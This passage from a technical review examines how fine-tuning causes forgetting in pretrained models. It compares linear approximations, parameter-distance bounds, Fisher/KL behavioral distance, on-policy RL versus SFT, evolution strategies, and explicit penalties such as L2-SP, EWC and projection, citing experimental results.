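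Whether the theory applies also depends on the learning rate. On a news-classification task the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the search over learning rates, which selected a larger rate for its better score, although a very small one could probably have solved the task within the linear regime. A developer who tunes the learning rate only for the new task may therefore leave the regime where the theory applies. Malladi and colleagues' kernel for Adam also describes only the early stage of training, when each update is close to the sign of the gradient.

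*Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) both treat the linear approximation as reasonable for fine-tuning pretrained models, but they rely on earlier studies for this. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* is more cautious and adds an L2-SP penalty to keep the network nearly linear. For gradient flow on a squared-error loss, its bound on the parameter distance is proportional to

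$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha t}}{\alpha}$$

where $t$ is the training time. Without a penalty this becomes $t$, so only stopping limits it. With a penalty it never exceeds $1/\alpha$, however long the run.

The accompanying measurements, also on RoBERTa-base, used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They support the bound on distance better than the idea that a shorter distance always means a more linear network. On SST-2, a sentiment task, a weak penalty of 0.1 cut the parameter distance from 2.52 to 1.59, but the gap between the network and its linearized version grew from 2.79 to 3.40. A penalty of 50 reduced the distance to 0.29 and the gap to 1.71, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%.

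These experiments all involve classification with a fairly small model. They make the linear approximation plausible for short runs at a low learning rate on familiar tasks, but they give little reason to trust it for a long run at a high learning rate, or for training that teaches a model to write in a new way.

### Reusing features without keeping their strength

In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion analyze a much simpler network but do not linearize it in the weights. The task is linear regression with $d$ input features, of which only $s$ matter. The network represents each feature's coefficient as a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, and pretraining supplies some nonzero coefficients $\beta_i^0$.

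Each coefficient is a product $u_i v_i$, so the gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and vice versa. A coefficient built from sizable weights can therefore change quickly, while one built from weights near zero hardly moves at first. An inherited coefficient that keeps its sign adjusts almost at once, but a new one grows slowly for a long time. An inherited coefficient with the wrong sign has to shrink to nearly zero before it can grow the other way, which takes about twice as long as growing a new one under the same gradient.

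When there are fewer examples than features, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. In the limit where the two weights in each pair start with equal magnitudes, training to convergence selects among them by minimizing

$$R(\beta) = \sum_{\text{new}} |\beta_j| + \sum_{\text{inherited}} \big(|\beta_i| - \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\big)$$

New coefficients pay the usual L1 price, their absolute value. Inherited coefficients cost nothing if they keep their sign and $2|\beta_i|$ if they reverse it. Suppose that pretraining left the coefficients $(2,-1,0)$:

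| Final coefficients | Cost $R$ | Squared distance from $(2,-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(5,\,-0.1,\,0)$ | 0 | 9.81 |
| $(2,\,1,\,0)$ | 2 | 4 |
| $(2,\,-1,\,1)$ | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the furthest from the starting point, but the bias does not penalize it. The bias favors reusing the same features at whatever strength the new task requires, so it would not protect an old task that depended on the original strengths. A penalty on the squared distance between coefficients would resist changes in strength, so in this network it favors quite different solutions from those favored by gradient training.

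The benefit is that the new task needs less data. Let $m$ be the number of relevant features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and $f_0$ the number of irrelevant features it included. Without noise, training to convergence recovers the true coefficients from a number of examples of order

$$s + f_0 + m\log d$$

With a million features, 100 of them relevant, 5 still to learn and no irrelevant ones inherited, this comes to about 169, ignoring the unknown constant. If pretraining had found none of the relevant features, it would be about 1,480. The logarithm comes from searching among all the features, and it applies only to the relevant ones the model has yet to find.

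Early stopping is unnecessary when the labels have no noise, because the bias comes from the starting weights and the way the network multiplies them. With noisy labels, a model trained to convergence brings in irrelevant features to fit the noise. Declèves and his co-authors show that stopping in time can prevent this, because relevant features have a stronger and more consistent gradient. With enough data, all the relevant features enter the model before any new irrelevant one does. The proof assumes that the true coefficients are similar in size and the noise is moderate, and it adds the terms $m^2 + m f_0$ to the number of examples needed. The researchers believe a sharper analysis could remove these terms.

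They also give a rule for choosing the stopping time from the data. When the next feature is about to enter, the rule compares the size of that feature's gradient with a threshold that irrelevant features would rarely exceed, and ends training if the gradient is below it. Setting the threshold requires an upper bound on $m+f_0$, which a developer would have to guess.

Early stopping does not remove irrelevant features inherited from pretraining. The comparison method in the same work, a weighted Lasso, penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient but penalizes inherited ones less. It can therefore set the irrelevant ones to zero and recover exactly the relevant features, which the guarantee for stopping does not cover. Its penalty also does not depend on the inherited signs, so wrong signs do no harm. Neither method's guarantee always requires less data. These results assume random, independent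 inputs and a network with no interaction between features, so they illustrate a mechanism but cannot predict how a language model will behave.

### Bounds based on the distance moved

An older approach leaves out the training path and asks only how far the weights have moved. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, proved a bound for feed-forward networks with $L$ layers. If layer $j$ moves at most $D_j$ from its pretrained weights, and its weights have size at most $B_j$, then with high probability the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

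$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{D_j}{B_j}\right)\prod_{j=1}^{L}2B_j$$

plus a small term that does not depend on the distance. The factor $C$ depends on the inputs, the loss function and the number of classes. Both $D_j$ and $B_j$ use the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the layer's weight matrix.

The number of weights does not appear directly in the formula. This may explain why a huge model can learn from a small dataset without overfitting, since a model that starts from good weights does not have to move far from them. A model allowed to move twice as far needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

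The bound can still be too large to be useful. In a network of 30 layers with every $B_j$ equal to 1, the product alone is about a billion. With 10,000 examples and $C=1$, the distances would have to add up to less than one ten-millionth for the bound to fall below 1. The loss in this theorem never exceeds 1, so a bound above that gives no information. A short run does not guarantee distances nearly that small. With Adam and a step budget of 0.01, the limit on each weight still allows a row of 4,096 weights to move by about 41.

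Gouk and colleagues themselves found, on a small image classifier, that such bounds were too loose to guarantee performance or to choose between models. The measured complexity also leveled off as they allowed the weights to move further, and they suspected that early stopping had ended training before the weights could move that far.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not distinguish early stopping from a penalty, because it gives the same guarantee to every method that reaches the same training loss within the same distance of the pretrained weights. It also does not cover forgetting, because the training and test losses are both measured on the new task. If the labels come from a weak supervisor, the bound limits how often the student will disagree with that supervisor on new inputs, but this is little help in estimating how often the student will be right.

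Later work has refined the measure of distance without removing these limits. *LENSLLM* (2025) restates a bound by Ju and others that uses the curvature of the loss at each layer, and points out that the bound does not account for the architecture of transformers. For networks that start from weights derived from a known algorithm, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) again finds a gap proportional to the distance and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The starting weights must not depend on the fine-tuning data, and a language model may violate this condition if its pretraining text included the same examples.

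*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tracks a data-dependent generalization bound during training, which is closer to what a stopping rule requires. The bound becomes looser as networks get deeper, and the paper tests it on a language model by training only a classification head on top.

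## Measuring change in weights and change in behavior

A bound on parameter distance treats movement in every weight alike. Even in a network with two weights, this distance may be a poor measure of how much the outputs change.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

Suppose the network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$, passes the result through a ReLU (a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), and multiplies by a second weight $b$:

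$$f(x) = b\,\max(0,\,a x)$$

Moving from $(a,b)=(1,1)$ to $(2,\,0.5)$ doubles the first weight and halves the second, which leaves the output unchanged for every input. The distance moved is $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}=1.118$. A move of the same length from $(1,1)$ to $(1.79,\,1.79)$ multiplies the output for every positive input by about 3.2. An L2-SP penalty would be the same for both moves.

Larger networks have the same freedom, since we can scale up the weights going into a ReLU unit and scale down those coming out of it. Transformers have similar freedoms, for example between the scale of a normalization layer and the weights that follow it.

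Gradient training uses only part of this freedom. In the example, the slope of the loss along $a$ is $b$ times some factor, and the slope along $b$ is $a$ times the same factor. If the steps are small, $a^2-b^2$ therefore stays constant. A run that starts from $(1,1)$ keeps the two weights equal and never reaches $(2,\,0.5)$, so within that run, parameter distance is a good guide to the change in output. It would not be a good guide if the weights changed at random.

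### The Fisher matrix

For small changes, a single formula connects the two distances. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to output $y$ on input $x$, and let $\Delta = w-w_0$. Write $s$ for the gradient of $\log p_w(y\mid x)$ at $w_0$, and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives there. Then

$$\log p_{w_0+\Delta}(y\mid x) \approx \log p_{w_0}(y\mid x) + s^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

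The forward KL divergence is the average of $\log p_{w_0} - \log p_{w_0+\Delta}$ over outputs drawn from the original model. Probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of $s$ zero, so the linear term drops out. For the same reason, the average of $H$ is minus the average of $ss^\top$. What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{w_0}\,\|\,p_{w_0+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{w_0}}\big[s\,s^\top\big]$$

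The Fisher information matrix $F$ is large along directions where a small change in the weights alters the outputs a lot, and zero along directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state the same relation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, but with the tuned model as the first argument of the divergence. The order makes no difference for small changes, because the two divergences differ only in third-order and higher terms.

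To try this on the two-weight network, let its output be the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and set $x=1$. The KL divergence is then half the squared change in output, and every entry of $F$ is 1.

| Move from (1, 1) to | Fisher estimate | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| (1.079, 1.079) | 0.0125 | 0.0135 |
| (1.79, 1.79) | 1.25 | 2.43 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0 |

The estimate is close to the true value for the short move but only about half of it for the long one. It also gives a positive divergence for the move that doesn't change the model's behavior, because the equivalent weights lie on a curve and the formula treats them as lying on a straight line.

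For a model with seven billion weights, $F$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so practical methods usually keep only the diagonal. In this example, the diagonal gives 0.625 for both of the long moves. Without the entries that link $a$ to $b$, the Fisher-weighted distance separates these moves no better than the plain distance does.

The formula also describes KL divergence rather than the loss on an old task. That loss can have a linear term too if the model had not finished learning the task. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) examines this case in convolutional image classifiers. In the setting where forgetting was slow, the linear term accounted for 57% of the damage to the old task. Where forgetting was fast, curvature accounted for 77%, but a warning signal computed from the old task's curvature and the new task's gradient had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the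 damage. This may be because the curvature changed quickly along the training path, so a measurement at one point did not describe the whole path.

### Which inputs to measure on

Behavioral distance, unlike parameter distance, depends on the inputs used to measure it. All versions of the two-weight network above output zero on negative inputs, so the behavioral distance between them on those inputs is zero. $F$ also depends on the inputs, because its definition averages over $x$. In the earlier example where one displacement raised the pretraining loss by either 0.04 or 3.86, the difference came from the curvatures of the loss on the pretraining data.

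If the inputs come from the old task itself, a small KL divergence guarantees that little is lost. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a proof. The difference in average reward between two models is limited by how much their distributions over whole responses differ, and Pinsker's inequality limits that difference by the square root of half the KL divergence. For responses of $H$ tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, this gives

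$$\text{reward lost} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} H \bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. With 200 tokens and $\bar D = 0.0001$, the model can lose at most 0.1. With $\bar D = 0.01$ the bound is 1, which is no guarantee at all.

A general-purpose model has too many old tasks to measure them all. A developer can measure the divergence on the new task's prompts instead, but the proof does not apply to that measurement. Experiments would have to show whether it is still informative about forgetting.

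### How the two distances change during training

*Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) was among the first papers to compare distance in weights with distance in behavior during training. The researchers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured behavioral distance as the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the output probabilities of two versions of the network on the same images. A few hundred images were enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent.

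Early in training, a given change in the weights changed the outputs a lot. The ratio of output change to weight change then fell and leveled off near epoch 60, about when the test error stopped improving. The weights and outputs both kept changing after that. For most of the run, epochs with larger weight changes tended to have smaller output changes.

These networks started from random weights, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. If it does, cutting a run in half would reduce the behavioral change by a smaller fraction than the parameter distance, because the early steps change behavior the most.

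### The KL law in *RL's Razor*

The best-known evidence that behavioral distance predicts forgetting comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, which also supplied the learning-forgetting frontier described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure and added no KL penalty.

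Reinforcement learning left scores on the old tasks almost unchanged, while SFT caused more forgetting, especially in mathematics. A robot-control model with seven billion parameters showed the same pattern when the researchers trained it to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers. The tradeoff for SFT was much the same in language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

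To look for a cause, they built a task small enough to train networks on hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They pretrained a three-layer network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Each method yielded about 500 models, including checkpoints saved partway through training.

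They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure. The $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs, reverse KL (tuned model first) | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
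| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Hidden activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Models trained by either method fell on the same forward-KL curve. So did models trained with two different sets of arbitrary labels, although their frontiers differed.

The table gives only limited support to behavioral distance in general, because the L2 distance between outputs is also behavioral and did no better than two of the weight measures. One possible reason is that it barely changes when a probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a drop that forward KL does detect. The comparison with the Fisher-weighted distance is also uneven, because Shenfeld and his co-authors computed $F$ on inputs from the old task and the KL divergence on inputs from the new one. If the quadratic approximation held, their Fisher-weighted distance should have tracked the change in behavior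 on the old task closely. Its modest score suggests that the weights had moved too far for the approximation, or that the estimate of $F$ was poor.

In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld et al. attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but the fit could also be weaker because other causes of forgetting matter more in large models.

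### Oracle labels and on-policy training

A correlation alone does not show that a smaller divergence causes less forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for ParityMNIST would keep the network closest to its pretrained behavior, and ran SFT on those. Suppose that the pretrained network gives each even digit probability 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02 when it sees a 4. The closest fully correct distribution gives each even digit 0.2, a reverse KL of 0.105. Always answering 0 is just as correct, but its reverse KL is 1.715. (The forward KL is infinite for any model that gives the odd digits exactly zero probability, though a real network never quite does.)

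SFT on these oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's tradeoff. So SFT does not have to forget more than reinforcement learning, and how much it forgets depends heavily on the outputs the labels train the model to produce. The oracle labels also changed the path of training without a penalty on either distance or an early stop. However, they require knowing every acceptable answer, which is rarely possible for open-ended text.

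The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just generated. Keeping only the correct responses gives the distribution closest to the current model, in reverse KL, among all distributions that produce only correct responses. Repeating this step moves the model toward correct answers while preserving its relative preferences among them. SFT, by contrast, may train the model toward answers it would almost never have given.

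Unlike SFT, GRPO also lowers the probability of bad responses. On the chemistry questions, the researchers separated this factor from the use of on-policy data. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used good and bad examples from other sources behaved like SFT. The difference therefore appears to come from the on-policy data.

Their theorem states that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, converge to the successful model closest to the starting one, but it relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also notes that the theory is naturally stated in reverse KL, while the empirical law often uses forward KL. This mismatch is less serious because, for a fixed success rate below 100%, both are minimized by the same distribution, which is the original with its correct and incorrect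 parts rescaled. Minimizing one or the other may still give different results if the network cannot represent that distribution exactly.

### Later tests

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. To see why, they represented old and new abilities as two bell curves and measured how much a simple model's distribution overlapped each. When the simple model was a single bell curve, SFT did less damage. Raising the overlap with the new curve by 0.9 reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.64 under the SFT objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. When the model had two curves, SFT did more damage. It reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. The researchers consider the second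 case closer to a real language model.

Their experiments with language models support the on-policy explanation. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to the tradeoff, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT on correct responses from the initial model still caused forgetting, apparently because training moved the model away from those responses. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially.

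Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the KL law on a different kind of fine-tuning, learning facts from new documents, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They measured KL on the training documents and correlated it with declines in instruction following (the IFEval benchmark) and mathematics.

| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
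|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In three of the four biomedical cases, the correlation has the wrong sign, so models that had changed more on the new documents tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The results are too weak to refute the law, but they don't support relying on it in this setting.

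A model that has learned a new fact should predict the documents containing it differently, so some of the KL divergence on new-task inputs is intended. The same measurement also includes any unnecessary change. In ParityMNIST the unnecessary part could be large, because many different labelings were equally correct.

### Large movements with small effects

Evolution strategies are a harder test of parameter distance because they train a model by randomly changing its weights. At each step, the method makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies on the task, and moves the original toward the copies that scored best. Much of the noise has no effect on the score and accumulates in the weights.

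Two studies of evolutionary strategies reached opposite conclusions about forgetting. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic game. After 500 steps, its weights had moved about a thousand times as far as under GRPO, and its score on the common-sense test HellaSwag had dropped by roughly 10% from its best value. They attributed the forgetting to the size and spread of the weight changes. Performance on the arithmetic game had nearly peaked by step 200, while the HellaSwag score kept declining, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the forgetting with little loss of arithmetic performance.

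Ba and colleagues trained four models on larger sets of mathematics problems. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models largely kept their abilities on held-out tasks. For the three models trained on grade-school problems, average single-answer accuracy on five other tasks stayed within half a percentage point of its starting value for the two Qwen models and rose by 1.5 points for the Llama model. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' result came from overfitting to a training set of only 200 examples. The later evidence is also broader, since the earlier result comes from one model, one training task and one old benchmark.

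Ba and her colleagues also reset the smallest weight changes in the trained models to zero. In the smallest Qwen model, one threshold restored 92% of the changed weights to their original values and reduced the parameter distance by about a third. As they raised the threshold, performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed a very large share of the changes. Most of the changes had therefore contributed little to the new skill.

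*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) is consistent with this. Under evolution strategies, the squared distance the weights moved grew in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, but under GRPO it did not. After 79 steps, evolution strategies had moved a Qwen model 5,200 times as far as GRPO had, and a Llama model 2,900 times as far. The other study found ratios of only 41 to 44, so the ratio must depend heavily on how each method is run.

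Which weights change can matter more than how many change. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, froze nearly all of a LoRA adapter and trained a fixed number of its entries, selected either at random or by the size of their gradients before training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the selection method made little difference in most tests. With 50,000 trained entries, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with random selection and about 62% with gradient-based selection. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the same model was trained with 10,000 entries. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 9.5% to only 9.8% with random selection, but to 64.2% with gradient-based selection.

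This result is explained by how the gradients add up. For this model on competition mathematics, successive SFT gradients pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76, so the updates to almost any set of entries accumulated steadily. Under GRPO the similarity was 0.04, and most updates canceled out. These experiments measured the new skill, not forgetting, so they do not show that a well-chosen set of entries would protect old abilities.

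Counting the weights that changed is also unreliable. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched only because the 16-bit format used to store them rounded small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and the updates were no longer sparse.

### What a step limit controls

A step limit fixes the number of updates, and together with the learning rates it fixes the step budget $S$. Its effect on behavior depends on whether the updates line up. If plain gradient descent follows a steady gradient $g$, the displacement is $-Sg$, and the Fisher approximation gives

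$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,S^2\, g^\top F g$$

Halving the budget then cuts the divergence to a quarter. If the updates are instead independent noise with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma$ per step, the average divergence after $t$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 t\,\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)$$

so it grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but with the square of the learning rate.

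*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of change in a single run. Small transformers were pretrained on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned with Adam on text from which half of the rules had been deleted. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in the text they generated. Internally, they still treated a deleted rule as equivalent to the retained ones with the same meaning, and could use it to predict what came next. That ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more steps.

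The models dropped the deleted rules after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, as a steady gradient would produce. Their internal representations decayed after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as expected from accumulated noise. With a third of the learning rate, dropping the rules therefore takes three times as many steps and the internal decay takes nine times as many. Two runs with the same number of steps can end with similar outputs but different amounts of internal damage, and the run with the lower learning rate should have less.

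A penalty toward the pretrained weights limited the slow drift without affecting the fast change, and could even preserve the representations of the deleted rules. This suggests that the penalty helps little in a short run, because the drift has hardly begun, but may help a great deal in a long one.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a transformer they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. Until then, adding a little French to the training data immediately restored its French. In Qwen code models, the researchers found a similar gap between the two changes only in limited cases. Their main experiments also remove old patterns without teaching new ones, which is simpler than most fine-tuning.

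A step limit most directly controls parameter distance, because it caps how far the weights can move from their pretrained values. How close they come to that cap depends on how well the gradients from different steps align, and in SFT they can align closely. Parameter distance is useful for comparing checkpoints from one run or judging whether a linear approximation is plausible, but it is a poor basis for comparing models trained by different methods.

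Behavioral distance is better for that comparison, preferably measured on prompts that test the abilities the developer wants to keep. Forward KL is also convenient to monitor. The developer can generate responses from the original model once, store their probabilities, and compute the probability of the same responses under each new checkpoint, whereas reverse KL requires new responses from every checkpoint. A developer could end the run when forward KL reaches a chosen limit, which would still be early stopping rather than a penalty.

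## Experiments comparing explicit penalties with ordinary fine-tuning

Most experiments comparing a penalty toward the starting weights with ordinary fine-tuning use image classifiers and date from 2018 to 2023. The models are old and small by current standards, but the experiments still matter here because several measure performance on both old and new tasks.

### L2-SP on small image datasets

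Li and colleagues tested L2-SP on ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network. They started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, or on Places 365, a collection of scenes. They fine-tuned these networks on much smaller datasets, chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and repeated each final run five times. The baseline used ordinary weight decay.

| New task (training images per class) | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on source task, weight decay | Points lost on source task, L2-SP |
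|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors, scenes (80) | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs, breeds (100) | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, objects (30) | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, objects (60) | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The penalized networks did better on both the new task and the old one. The gain in new-task accuracy shrank with more data, falling from 2.0 to 1.1 points on Caltech 256 when the number of images per class doubled. The penalty added less than 1% to the computation per step.

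To measure forgetting, the researchers put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network without retraining it. This test is strict because the old output layer will fail even if fine-tuning only rearranges the network's internal features without destroying the information in them. The features stayed closer to the originals under L2-SP than under weight decay. In the deepest layers, the original activations predicted the new ones fairly well after training with L2-SP ($R^2$ around 0.6), but much less well after training with weight decay.

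### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any weight. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017 for networks that learn a series of tasks, charges more for weights that matter to the old task:

$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j F_{jj}\,(w_j - w_{0,j})^2$$

Here $F_{jj}$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, computed on inputs from the old task. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is the earlier approximation to the KL divergence on those inputs, with only the diagonal terms kept. It therefore measures how far the parameters have moved as an estimate of how much the model's behavior has changed. The developer needs old-task data to compute the penalty.

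In Li and colleagues' experiments, Fisher weighting did not help on the new tasks, where accuracy was the same as with plain L2-SP or up to 0.4 points lower. It reduced forgetting slightly, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. On MIT Indoors, for example, the drop in accuracy on the source task went from 5.3 to 4.9 points.

A small gain is unsurprising. In the earlier two-direction example with the favorable pretraining curvatures, a penalty weighted by those curvatures gives the best possible tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Yet it lowers forgetting only from 0.041 to 0.039 compared with the run stopped after 20 steps, at the same new-task loss, because the stopped run has barely moved in the sensitive direction.

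### What the baseline leaves open

Li and his co-authors described their procedure as early stopping, and concluded that L2-SP helps even when early stopping is used. But every run lasted 9,000 steps with 64 images per step, or about 107 passes through the MIT Indoors training set and 37 through the larger Caltech set. They therefore compared a penalty with a long run of fixed length, and did not choose the stopping time to suit the baseline.

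Weight decay makes the baseline harder to interpret because some of the forgetting may come from its pull toward zero rather than from learning the new task. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, one of the values used, the learning rates of all steps sum to 63, and momentum of 0.9 raises the effective total to 630. A weight unaffected by the new data would then shrink by 6 percent at a decay strength of 0.0001 and by almost half at 0.001.

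*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that adding weight decay during fine-tuning increased forgetting in networks that reconstruct images. The proposed reason is that training covered only part of each image, so the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the rest of the image.

The choice of datasets may also make the penalty look more effective than it is. Gouk and colleagues left Stanford Dogs out of their main experiments because it overlaps with ImageNet, so the pretrained network may have been trained on its test images. Staying close to a network trained on the test images gives an advantage that would disappear on new photographs.

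On MIT Indoors, an earlier checkpoint of the baseline could match L2-SP only if the baseline's accuracy had reached about 84% during training and then fallen. The final scores don't show whether this happened.

### A fair comparison

A direct test would plot the two learning-forgetting frontiers described earlier, one for early stopping and one for L2-SP. The unpenalized runs should cover several learning rates, without weight decay, and save many checkpoints, most of them early. The L2-SP runs should use the same learning rates.

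Some of the unpenalized runs should be planned as short runs, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not yet benefited from a falling learning rate, which could make early stopping look worse than it is. Both methods should also supply the same number of candidate models. A frontier keeps only the best results, so the method with more attempts tends to look better by luck. Picking the models on validation data and scoring them on separate test data removes most of this advantage.

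Recent studies include parts of the design. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports forgetting at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the new data, which is a sensible place to stop if only the new task matters. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tracks losses on new and old data over 400 epochs for models that predict how atoms interact, using several methods, including frozen layers and a lower learning rate. However, it compares the methods at the same epoch, so one that merely learns more slowly will appear to forget less.

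Drawing frontiers properly can take many fine-tuning runs. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, used about 29,000 to compare language models pretrained with Muon and with AdamW. They summarized each comparison as the average distance between the two frontiers, with the sign showing which was better. Muon gave the better frontier when there was little pretraining data, and AdamW did when there was more. The ranking of explicit penalties and early stopping could also depend on the pretrained model, so experiments comparing them should use several.

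### Hard limits on distance

A developer can also forbid the weights from moving beyond a set distance. Gouk and colleagues, whose bound on the distance moved appeared earlier, check each layer after every training step. If the layer's weights $W$ are further than $\gamma$ from their pretrained values $W_0$, the algorithm pulls them straight back to the boundary:

$$W \leftarrow W_0 + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma}{\|W-W_0\|}\right)(W-W_0)$$

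This is called projection. Until some layer reaches its limit, the run is identical to ordinary fine-tuning. Early stopping could end training at that point, whereas projection lets the weights keep moving inside the permitted region, which may improve the fit.

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-101 on seven small datasets, measuring distance by either the Euclidean norm or the largest row sum, which their bound uses. The last column averages their results over all seven.

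| Method | Aircraft | Caltech 256 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.8% | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Penalty, row sums | 58.5% | 79.2% | 73.7% |
| L2-SP | 60.2% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| Label smoothing | 60.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Projection, Euclidean | 69.6% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Projection, row sums | 72.0% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Projection beat the penalty on average for both measures of distance, but not on Caltech 256 with either measure. In a linear model with a convex loss, the two approaches are equivalent because every penalty strength corresponds to some distance limit, but only if training reaches the minimum of the penalized loss. On a dataset of pet photographs, accuracy leveled off before the training loss settled. Stopping a penalized run when accuracy levels off therefore ends it before the data and the penalty balance, so the penalty strength alone no longer determines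 how far the weights have moved.

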